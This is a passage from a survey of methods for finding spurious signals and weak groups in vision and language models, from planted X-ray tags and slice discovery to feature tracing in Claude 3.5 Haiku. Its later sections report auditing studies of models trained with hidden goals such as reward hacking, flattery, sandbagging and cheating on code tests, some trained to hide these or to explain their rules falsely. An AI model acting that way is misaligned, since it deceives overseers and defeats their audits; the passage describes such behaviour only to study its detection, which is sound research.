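Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two the same. But the lower rating was still a 3, the middle of the scale, so a safety process that depends on someone rejecting the model would not have stopped it.

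For engineers who already suspect a signal, Adebayo and colleagues recommend generating explanations from images that contain it, for the class associated with it. A simpler check is to paste the signal, such as a tag, onto a few hundred X-rays and count how many predictions change. This measure, called the spurious score, needs only the model's outputs and works just as well for a blur as for a tag.

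### Traces that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how Adebayo and colleagues measured success. They made artificial heat maps for pictures of simple shapes. Some maps marked exactly where a stripe had been planted, and others were pure noise. On the measure for known signals, the exact maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. Because the measure barely separates a perfect explanation from a useless one, it is of little use for comparing the methods in between. The objection does not affect the study with 200 participants, which didn't use that measure.

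Cardozo and colleagues propose replacing the index with a second classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models, generated explanations from them, and trained the classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a spurious or a normal model. The score is the classifier's accuracy on models it has not seen, where guessing would give 50%.

Every explanation method tested did better than guessing. On one set of pictures, the classifier was 99–100% accurate with integrated gradients, 68–87% with influential training images, and 57–72% with a concept method. With the heat maps, it was at least 98% accurate even on pictures without the signal from unrelated classes, where a person would see nothing wrong.

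So heat maps can contain information about a spurious signal that people can't see. This qualifies the conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues but doesn't give engineers a way to find a signal they don't already know about. The classifier learned from 70 spurious and 70 normal models with the same planted signal, and anyone able to build such a collection already knows what the signal is. A classifier trained on tags has not been shown to recognise a model that relies on something else.

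### Searching all of ImageNet

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) gave a more practical reply in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They searched ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes used to train and test image classifiers, and found hundreds of signals that nobody had planted. They looked for harmful signals, meaning those that can on their own make a classifier predict a class when the object is missing.

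A classifier's last layer computes a class score as a weighted sum of activations. Neuhaus and colleagues collected these weighted activations for all the training images of a class and applied principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. This let them rewrite the class score as a sum of contributions, one for each direction:

f(x) = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + αₙ(x) + constant

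Each contribution tends to be large for a certain type of picture within the class. For hummingbirds, one contribution was large for pictures with a bird feeder. A feeder was visible in 15% of the training images, and part of a feeder was visible in another 15%.

For each class, the researchers took the 128 directions with the most variation. A program changed the pixels of a plain grey image to make each direction's contribution as large as possible, and the researchers kept the ten results that the classifier was most confident belonged to the class. A person then looked at each generated image alongside the five training photographs with the largest contribution and their Grad-CAM heat maps. A signal counted as spurious only if the generated image showed mainly something other than the class object, the five photographs shared that thing, and the heat maps were mostly off the object. The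 review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious signals in 233 classes remained.

Neuhaus and colleagues tested these findings on real photographs that contained the signal but not the object. Four classifiers, three of which had not been used in the search, labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They also labelled a picture of bees on a feeder as a hummingbird, although ImageNet has a class for bees.

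The researchers also built a test set with 75 such photographs for each of 100 signals. They used AUC to measure how well a classifier's confidence separates these photographs from real pictures of the class. The network from the search scored 0.63, and the best large models with the same 1,000 classes scored about 0.92. The test is hard because it includes only photographs that had fooled at least two of the four classifiers.

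This search succeeded where single heat maps fail because it sorted the pictures before anyone looked at them. Someone looking at a photograph of a hummingbird at a flower can't discover that feeders matter to the model, and even if the photograph includes a feeder, they may see both bird and feeder highlighted and not suspect a problem. The labeller saw five feeders side by side, and so could recognise the problem without having thought of it in advance. That suspicion also led to a testable prediction about new photographs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeats an older complaint that heat maps often help people form intuitions without producing any claim that a test could refute.

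The search works only on networks that have learned to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images, because the images generated from other networks are meaningless noise. The labeller has to recognise what the pictures have in common, and would probably miss a slight blur. Since ImageNet has no list of its spurious signals, nobody knows how many the search missed. An earlier search, which looked at single neurons and used looser criteria, reported 630 signals but missed the bird feeder.

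### Newer vision models

Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion has mostly held up for newer models, although few researchers have repeated their test. The methods that find unsuspected signals in these models compare large numbers of images, and most do not explain individual predictions.

*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) looked for photographs in which a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, reports an object that isn't there. In one version of the search, a language model suggested 50 scenes per object that might cause this mistake, and a program fetched matching photographs from the web. In the other, the program first altered an image of each scene until the vision-language model reported the object but a separate object detector did not, and then fetched photographs that resembled the altered image.

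For PaliGemma, the language model's suggestions alone led to 1,892 groups of misleading photographs, and the altered images led to 3,895. Most of the suggested associations were easy to understand, such as water cannons with fireboats. The altered images led to stranger ones, such as strings of beads in which PaliGemma reported a leopard. Across three models and 380 objects, the researchers found more than 19,000 groups. An engineer relying on guesses, even those of a language model, would have missed many of them.

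In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied models that rank pictures by how well they match a search term. Slice discovery, which looks for groups of cases with many errors, is difficult here because a search for "person" has no right answers. Instead, a second model writes captions for all the pictures, and a program checks which words are more common in the captions of the top results than in those of the whole set. In one model's results for "person", the share of Asian women was 19 percentage points higher than in the whole set. When they repeated the analysis on a different collection of faces, 14 of the 15 associations they could compare went in the same direction.

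The captions contain mistakes, but these matter less than one might expect. If the captioning model mentions a thing that is present with probability p and a thing that is absent with probability q, then:

observed difference = (p − q) × true difference

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.1, a true excess of 20 points would appear as 12 points. Mistakes shrink the difference but don't reverse it, as long as the captioner makes them at the same rate in the top results as elsewhere. The method can only find what captions mention, so it would have trouble with blur, as the labeller did.

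Some recent work tries to improve the explanations themselves. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, link a prediction to specific regions of specific training images by combining influence ranking with attribution. They report that this reveals reliance on planted patches that ordinary attribution misses. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) compares three networks by how often their explanations involve irrelevant concepts. Many explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts, and VGG had the largest number of implausible ones. Such counts don't show what the models rely on unless the explanations are faithful.

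### Language models

Language models can rely on irrelevant words, just as image models can rely on irrelevant pixels. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in 0.3% of the film reviews used to train a small model, GPT-2, so that one name always appeared with praise and another with criticism. The model classified 77% of ordinary reviews correctly, but its accuracy fell by 33 percentage points when the name contradicted the review. The researchers, who already knew which names to look for, traced much of the effect to a few components of the network. They also cite earlier work in which each attribution method was better at finding some planted words than others.

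Attribution seems more useful once a mistake is known. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) starts from wrong answers on four benchmarks and uses attribution to see which words in the prompt favoured the wrong answer over the right one. On three of the benchmarks, in most cases the attribution heat map alone showed what had gone wrong. The engineers already know about the failure, so this is closer to confirming a suspicion than to finding a hidden signal.

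The nearest equivalent to planting a hospital tag is in *AuditBench* (2026), which implanted hidden behaviours in 56 language models. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model prompts and read its answers. Some of the implanted behaviours may have been too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only 7 of 13 models from the set showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, a check much like the spurious score. Weak behaviours would make the task harder with every tool, though, so they don't explain why the agent did better without the internals.

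Researchers disagree about how much to expect from such tools. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, including spurious signals, because nobody has to name the concepts beforehand, which would remove the main limitation of TCAV. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues more pessimistically that post hoc methods in general can succeed but come with no guarantee, because ordinary training rewards correct predictions and does nothing to make the model explainable.

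Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested sparse autoencoders and two other tools that read activations on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, the model Gemma misread a function, apparently because its parameters were named "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". They collected many such experiments and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. On both models tested, the agent did no better with any of the three tools than with the conversation alone. This held for agents from three companies.

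This test measured prediction, so the tools might still suggest causes worth investigating. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never said that one caused the other. One tool's output made this causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour. As with the hospital tag, anyone who suspected that the parameter names mattered could check by changing them and running the model again.

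## Finding groups of cases where a model does badly

Engineers who have no particular signal to check for can start from the model's mistakes and look for what they have in common. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, did this with a network that detects 14 chest conditions. A radiologist looked through its mistakes on collapsed lungs and noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set, so that the researchers could score the two groups separately:

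| Collapsed-lung cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

The overall score looked good because 80% of the cases had a drain, which means a doctor had already found and treated the problem. The network did worst on the patients without a drain, who are in the most danger.

Finding this weakness took a specialist's judgement and many labels. Another way is to list the important groups in advance and measure the model's performance on each, though this misses any group nobody thinks of. The same researchers did this for a hip-fracture model with a nearly perfect AUC of 0.994, and found that it caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones.

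They also tried a program that used the network's activations to sort the collapsed-lung cases into clusters of similar cases. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of patients had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. The same program separated the known groups poorly on a collection of bone X-rays.

### The slice discovery problem

Slice discovery is the attempt to find such groups automatically. The method receives a trained model h and a set of cases with correct answers, but no labels that say which cases belong together. It has to return groups for which

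E[L(h(x), y) | S = 1] > E[L(h(x), y)] + ε

Here L is the loss, S = 1 means a case is in the group, and ε is a margin the engineer chooses. The average loss in the group must exceed the overall average by more than ε. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) states the problem in this form and adds that the group should be as coherent as possible, so that a person can see what its members share. Without that condition the problem would be trivial, because the group could be all the model's mistakes, which have a very high average loss. The cases must also be ones the model did not train on, because a neural network often gets nearly all its training cases right.

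### How Domino groups and names mistakes

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced the method that most later work uses for comparison. It has three steps:

1. Embed the images. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for an image, and similar images get similar lists. Domino uses embeddings from networks such as CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text and can embed phrases in the same space. A picture of a dog ends up close to the words "a dog".
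2. Fit a mixture model. This treats every case as a member of one of several hidden groups, each with its own typical embeddings, correct answers and predictions. The program looks for the groups that make the data most probable, by maximising Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ. In this formula, P(Sⱼ) is the share of cases in group j, zᵢ is the embedding of case i, yᵢ is the correct answer and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction.
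3. Name each group. The program averages the embeddings in the group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. Without the subtraction, the name would often just be the class.

The exponent γ controls how much the model's mistakes affect the grouping. At γ = 0, the answers and predictions have no effect, and the program groups images by appearance alone. A larger γ favours groups in which the model makes the same kind of error, such as calling a collapsed lung healthy.

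Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and one or more known weak groups. Some groups were rare in the training data, some had many wrong labels, and some broke a correlation the model could have relied on, as patients without drains do. Domino found only 36% of the groups, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods found. For photographs, the first name it chose was correct or a synonym for 35% to 41% of the groups, depending on the kind of group.

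Domino needs only a model's predictions. Using the model's internals as well, by replacing the CLIP embeddings with the activations of the photograph classifier under test, lowered precision by nearly 15 percentage points. The loss was much smaller for groups that broke a correlation, probably because a model that relies on a drain has to represent the drain. For those groups in photographs, though, simply sorting the cases by correct answer and prediction worked better than Domino's mixture model.

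### Measuring whether a group hangs together

Domino encourages coherent groups only indirectly, through clustering. Yu and colleagues turned coherence into a number that a program can maximise. They link each image to its k nearest neighbours among the embeddings, and define the manifold compactness of a group as

MC(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ qᵢⱼ

The sum runs over pairs of images in the group, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of the nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise. Compactness is therefore the average number of a member's nearest neighbours that are also in the group. "Manifold" refers to the idea that images occupy a thin, curved region of the space of all possible pixel values, where chains of neighbours indicate similarity better than straight-line distance does.

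The program then gives every image a weight w between 0 and 1, and chooses the weights that maximise

Σ wᵢLᵢ + λ · Σ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ

The first term rewards a high loss and the second rewards compactness, with λ setting the balance. A cap on the total weight keeps the group small. Yu and colleagues compared this with Domino, PlaneSpot and another rival on 886 of the benchmark's settings. The table shows what percentage of the ten images that each method placed most firmly in a group really belonged to the known weak group:

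| Kind of weak group | PlaneSpot | Domino | Manifold compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a correlation | 26.1 | 36.2 | 47.4 |
| Rare in training | 18.1 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| Wrong labels | 29.4 | 51.7 | 60.6 |

The method also scored highest on compactness, but that is no surprise, since it maximises compactness.

The program uses the loss, so it also applies to tasks other than classification. On a detector of pedestrians in driving scenes, it returned a group with an average precision of 53.8%, compared with 71.4% overall, and the sample images from the group had all been taken at night. On a classifier of blond hair, it returned a group of mostly men, with an accuracy of 33.8%, compared with 76.4% for all blond people. Both findings are plausible, but the program picked these images partly because the model got them wrong, so the figures don't measure how well the model does on all night-time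 pedestrians or all blond men.

### What people conclude from the groups

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people draw the right conclusions from looking at such groups. They trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs, and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on five kinds of object, including trains, giraffes and broccoli. For comparison, they made other groups by picking at random from the images the network missed. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 20 images from each of 12 groups and wrote down where they thought the model did badly, producing 180 hypotheses in total.

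The researchers then looked for other images that fitted each description. They found at least 15 images for 136 of the hypotheses, and counted a hypothesis as correct if the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on these images than on that kind of object in general.

| Images shown | Correct hypotheses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 6.7 points |
| PlaneSpot groups | 49% | 7.9 points |
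| Domino groups | 73% | 6.8 points |

Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant, but it was large, and it is good evidence that sorting the mistakes first can help. However, more than a quarter of the hypotheses from Domino were wrong, even though the photographs were easy. The study did not include specialists working on their own data.

Participants had no good way to tell which of their hypotheses were wrong. Hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all hypotheses from the two methods. The three people who saw each group all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups.

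### Why a coherent group can mislead

Suppose engineers test a detector on 1,000 photographs of trains, 200 of which show snow. A slice discovery method returns 20 similar photographs, all with snow, and the detector missed the train in 16 of them.

| Photographs | Number | Train found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Discovered group | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Other photographs with snow | 180 | 136 | 76% |
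| All photographs with snow | 200 | 140 | 70% |

The engineers name the group "trains in snow", but the detector does just as well in snow as elsewhere. Every image in the group fits the name, and accuracy on the group is 50 points below average only because the method selects for mistakes. It took 16 of the 60 misses in snow and left out nearly all the successes. Those 16 photographs may still reveal a real weakness, such as missing trains half hidden by a blizzard, but the name is too broad. Keeping the detector out of snowy regions would not improve its overall accuracy.

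The remedy is to collect new cases that fit the name and measure the model's accuracy on them. With 40 new photographs and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 7 points, so a 20-point drop would usually be visible. With 15 photographs, the minimum in the study by Johnson and colleagues, the standard error is about 12 points, so some of their verdicts are probably wrong.

Collecting the cases used to be the hard part. For example, searching hotel reviews for the word "location" finds only 6% of the reviews that discuss location. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces SemSlicer, a tool that uses language models to find the cases instead. The user describes a group, a large model turns the description into a yes-or-no question and can label a few examples, and a smaller model answers the question for every text in the dataset. This cost between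 $0.26 and $9.56 per group for 6,000 comments, compared with an estimated $432 for human labellers.

SemSlicer's groups were often inaccurate, but they were good enough to test whether a classifier does worse on a particular group. Across 26 groups with known members, the classifiers did significantly worse on seven. Tests on SemSlicer's versions of the groups found all seven, with one false alarm. SemSlicer does not generate the group descriptions itself, so it complements Domino, which does.

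In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) found that the usual name for a failing group in a standard benchmark was too broad. In this benchmark, a model has to tell land birds from water birds, and most training pictures show each bird against its usual background. Researchers therefore treat "land birds on water" as the group where models fail, but the model in this study classified about 80% of them correctly.

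Konforti and colleagues used a concept bottleneck model to find out what was wrong with the rest. This model first predicts named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. They grouped the mistakes by the concepts behind them. In one group of land birds, the model had wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The mistakes came from size and background together. Domino, which has no access to the concepts, sometimes gave groups the wrong name, such as "man" for a group of women's faces.

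On this benchmark, 83% of the top ten images in the new method's groups belonged to the known weak groups, compared with 62% for Domino on the same model. Here a readable intermediate step did improve the search for weaknesses. This step also required people to label every training image with concepts, and the list of concepts included the background, so the researchers had already supplied the word the method needed. *HiBug2* (2025) argues that papers in this field tend to design their own datasets and make few comparisons, which is a reason for caution about all these rankings.

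### Naming the weaknesses of language models

Developers of language models already have plenty of labelled mistakes, because benchmarks record whether each answer was right. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses these records to list a model's weaknesses in words. A language model first writes down the skill that each question requires. A program then groups the skills into clusters and keeps dividing each cluster into smaller ones, which produces a tree that runs from broad skills down to single questions. The language model names every branch.

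The program then works down the tree and applies a binomial test at each branch to check whether accuracy is significantly below a threshold. It reports a branch only if its larger sub-branches are also weak. If a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic, the program moves on to the sub-branches instead of reporting "algebra". On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that applied trigonometry to geometry.

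Completing the tree before anyone looks at the scores avoids the problem with the trains, because the program cannot pick out the failures within a branch. Zeng and colleagues also checked the weaknesses on held-out questions, where accuracy was generally below the threshold too. However, they test many branches and do not correct for the number of tests. If 100 branches had an accuracy exactly at the threshold, a 5% test would flag about five of them by chance.

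A weak branch can also point to a fault in the evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked far below some much weaker models on a branch about ethical and sensitive communication. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters preferred the models that complied.

In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) object that a question's topic does not show what went wrong. A model that fails a geometry question may understand the geometry but make an arithmetic mistake. Their program gives a language model each wrong answer, along with correct answers from other models, and asks it to identify the first major error. The program then sorts the errors into types. It produced 17 types from about 7,000 mistakes by 83 models, and "missing required element" was the second most common. On three benchmarks meant to test reasoning or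 knowledge, about 44% of the errors were more technical, such as miscounting.

These failure types are useful for deciding what to work on, but less useful for predicting failures, since nobody can tell from a question alone that the answer will leave something out. The types also depend on how one language model interpreted another's answers. In a check that was not demanding, a second model chose between the assigned type and a random other one, and picked the assigned type 92% of the time.

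*FailureScope* (2026) groups benchmark questions that the same models fail. In its test of 18 models, 87% of the groups contained questions from more than one benchmark, so a developer who studied each benchmark separately would miss what those questions have in common. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person confirms whether a few cases belong to a suspected group, and the program uses those answers to find more cases that belong to it.

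### What the methods need and what they miss

All of these methods depend on knowing which answers are wrong, which can be hard to establish for medical images. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the labels in the chest X-ray collection from the drain study came from written reports, and that some images taken after treatment are still labelled positive. A program may count a correct answer on such an image as a mistake, and it cannot distinguish a group of wrong labels from a group of wrong predictions.

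Clustering methods also cannot find failures that the data do not contain. If no test photograph shows a train in fog, clustering cannot reveal how well the detector recognises trains in fog. Some newer methods therefore generate new cases. *ProbeLLM* (2026) generates new questions based on existing benchmarks, and *FailureAtlas* (2025) does something similar for models that generate images. Even when the data contain the relevant cases, the embedding may not distinguish them from others. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that networks learn to ignore irrelevant differences in how an image was taken, so clusters based on their embeddings may not separate a faulty scanner's images from a good one's.

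Finally, finding a weak group does not show why the model does badly on it. Earlier studies had found that collapsed-lung detectors work better for one sex than the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used slice discovery to look for the reason and found that the weak groups differed in how many patients had chest drains. The researchers then balanced the data so that drains were equally common in men and women, and the significant difference in performance disappeared. Slice discovery suggested the cause, but an experiment was needed to support it. Finding which part of a network is responsible for a failure requires other methods.

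### Using a known weak group

Once engineers have confirmed a weak group, they can track it. Yang and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy on each group as new data come in, and testing every new version of the model on the same groups. *CASPER* (2026) uses groups to decide which tests to rerun first after a change to a system built on a language model. A company can also delay a product's release where it performs badly. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that delays a new detector in places where it snows.

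Another option is to hand the weak cases to a person, which is a form of safe failure. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and makes 40 mistakes in a weak group of 100 and 45 in the other 900, for a total of 85. If a person takes over the weak group and is wrong 10% of the time, the total falls to 55. But if the group's name was misleading and the model was wrong on only 5 of the 100, the handover raises the total from 50 to 55 and adds the cost of the person's work.

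The system also has to recognise the group before anyone knows the correct answer. This is easy for night-time driving, since a car has a clock and a light sensor. It is much harder for collapsed lungs without a drain. The system can only check for a drain, and most people who have a chest X-ray don't have one, whether or not they are ill. A hospital that sent every X-ray without a drain to a radiologist would hardly be using the model.

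## Tracing a language model's failures to internal causes

Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. When they asked about a lesser-known researcher, Josh Batson, it said it could not confidently name one. A benchmark would record the first answer as a mistake, and slice discovery might group it with other false citations, but neither would explain why the model named a paper for Karpathy and declined to name one for Batson.

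In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) concluded that Karpathy's name had activated internal features that normally respond to familiar people and topics, and that these features had suppressed others that make the model decline to answer.

### From a wrong answer to a suspect feature

An investigator can start by recording the activations at one layer while the model produces the wrong answer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) then breaks this list, a, down into internal features in two steps:

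f = ReLU(W_enc · a + b_enc)

â = W_dec · f + b_dec

The first equation calculates the strength of every feature. W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature, b_enc shifts each result up or down, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The second equation rebuilds the activations from these strengths. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, d, and b_dec is a constant. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise a loss such as

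‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

Here λ sets how heavily training penalises active features relative to reconstruction errors. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. No feature represents the SAE's reconstruction error, a − â, so an investigator who looks only at features will miss any cause in that error.

SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, of which fewer than 1% are active on a given input, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*. Even 1% of the smaller number is about 160 features, so the investigator needs to rank them. One way is to choose a score s that measures how strongly the model favours the wrong answer over the right one, and estimate each feature's effect on it:

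effect of feature i ≈ fᵢ · (∇s · dᵢ)

Here ∇s is the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. Suppose a feature has a strength of 4, and moving the activations one unit in its direction raises s by 0.5. The feature then accounts for about 2 units of s. If s is the log odds of the wrong answer against the right one, removing the feature should cut those odds by a factor of e², or about 7.

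The investigator next reads the texts that activate the top features most strongly and forms a hypothesis, for example that one feature responds to familiar names and makes the model answer. The hypothesis has to be tested by experiment, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. In an ablation, the investigator subtracts the feature's contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the activations and lets the model continue. In steering, they add or subtract a chosen multiple of the feature's direction, dᵢ. If the hypothesis is right, removing the feature should make the model decline to answer, and adding it while the model processes a question about an unfamiliar person should make the model invent an answer.

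Lindsey and colleagues extended this method from one layer to the whole model. They used a relative of the SAE, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, to build a more readable copy of Haiku by replacing many of its neurons with these features. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature influenced other features and the output. They removed weak connections and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

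The graph describes the copy, which differs from Haiku, so it provides only hypotheses about Haiku itself. The copy also uses Haiku's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and the graph doesn't explain how those patterns arise. The researchers tested their hypotheses by strengthening or inhibiting features in Haiku. They settled the labels and groups before these tests so that the results could not influence their choices.

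### Why Haiku invented a citation

The researchers first studied an easier pair of questions. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of such a person. The graph showed "can't answer" features pushing it towards the apology. Features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switched on these "can't answer" features, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also strengthened them.

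When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened these features for the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Inhibiting the "known answer" features for the question about Jordan sometimes made Haiku respond as though uncertain.

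In the question about Karpathy, several of the same "known answer" features were active, although less strongly than for Jordan. Strongly inhibiting them strengthened the "can't answer" features, and eventually Haiku declined to name a paper. In the question about Batson, none of the "known answer" features were active. Turning them on made Haiku invent a paper, and the effect grew as the researchers increased them. These experiments support the explanation that a familiar name leads Haiku to answer even when it has no reliable answer to the particular question.

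This explanation is more useful than the label "hallucination", because a developer could test it by asking the model for obscure facts about other well-known people. But the researchers traced only one invented citation this way, so we can't infer how many others have the same cause.

Unexpectedly, strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Interesting effects also often required changes much larger than the features' normal strengths. Almost any disturbance that large might make a model apologise, so a useful control is to push the activations equally far in a random direction. If that has the same effect, the feature's label does not explain the result. The Haiku experiments give some evidence against such a general disturbance, because strengthening the "known" features made the model answer and inhibiting them made it decline.

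A later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes more influences on the same "unknown answer" path. When Haiku played a preschool child, preschool-related features made it decline hard problems. A feature for difficult problems also affected the path, but it was active when Haiku played a graduate student too, so it could not cause a refusal on its own. An investigator who stopped at the first feature that changed the output would have missed this combination.

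Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to publish. In a less successful case, they asked Haiku what to ask a patient with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. It sensibly suggested asking about chest pain. The graph included features for a blocked blood supply to the heart, but the listed symptoms activated them only weakly, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had compared possible diagnoses.

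### Looking for an unknown fault

The Haiku investigators were looking for the cause of a known failure, but an auditor may have to find out whether anything is wrong at all. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to investigate without telling them what the objective was. It was reward hacking, or getting high scores from the grading system in ways its designers did not intend. *AuditBench* reports that three of the four teams found it.

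Nanda, Smith and colleagues count the discovery of a hidden goal, in work by Marks and colleagues, among the successes of sparse autoencoders. But that work also included techniques that use only the model's text, such as making it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Four teams took part in the exercise, which is too few to measure how much each tool contributed, and no team can repeat it once they know the answer. In a separate exercise by Taylor and colleagues, the text alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

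The AI agent in *AuditBench*, by contrast, could repeat its investigations. The researchers implanted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, by training models on either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

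| Tools given to the agent | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that generates openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that sets up the target to write user messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that chooses how the target's answers begin | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

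Tools that used activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, on average, for the models that were easiest to audit. These models had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. When that training was stronger, the same tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points. Overall, sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model.

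Tools that read a model's activations helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. An agent investigating the model through conversation alone discovered this in only 1 of 16 investigations. It succeeded in 8 when it also had a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which showed it features for AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two text-based tools, and in 14 with another tool that reads activations.

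Sometimes the SAE gave the agent a good clue that it didn't follow up. For a model that wrote code to pass particular tests without solving the problem, the SAE showed features for the format of programming competition questions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The researchers used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the agent, and they suggest that more capable agents may depend less on how a tool presents its evidence.

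### When a model's own explanation is wrong

Tools that inspect a model's internals should be most useful when the model's own account of its behaviour is missing or false. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, each using its own hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. A model might use a car's price and colour to decide whether to buy it. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and others confidently described a rule based on entirely different facts.

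An AI agent saw ten decisions from a model and, in some tests, the output of one interpretability tool for those decisions. It then predicted the model's decisions on new cases. When the model's own explanations were correct, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When explanations were absent or false, gradient-based methods improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

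The researchers also derived a limit on how much any tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Y is the model's decision on a new case X, W is the tool's output, D is the set of ten decisions, and V is the model's explanation. The quantity I measures how much information the tool adds about the decision once the agent has everything else. If the tool adds none, even an agent that uses information perfectly cannot predict better with it. A gain of five points requires at least 0.005 nats, which is less than a hundredth of a bit. The formula gives only an upper limit on the gain, so a tool may add a lot of information that the agent fails to use.

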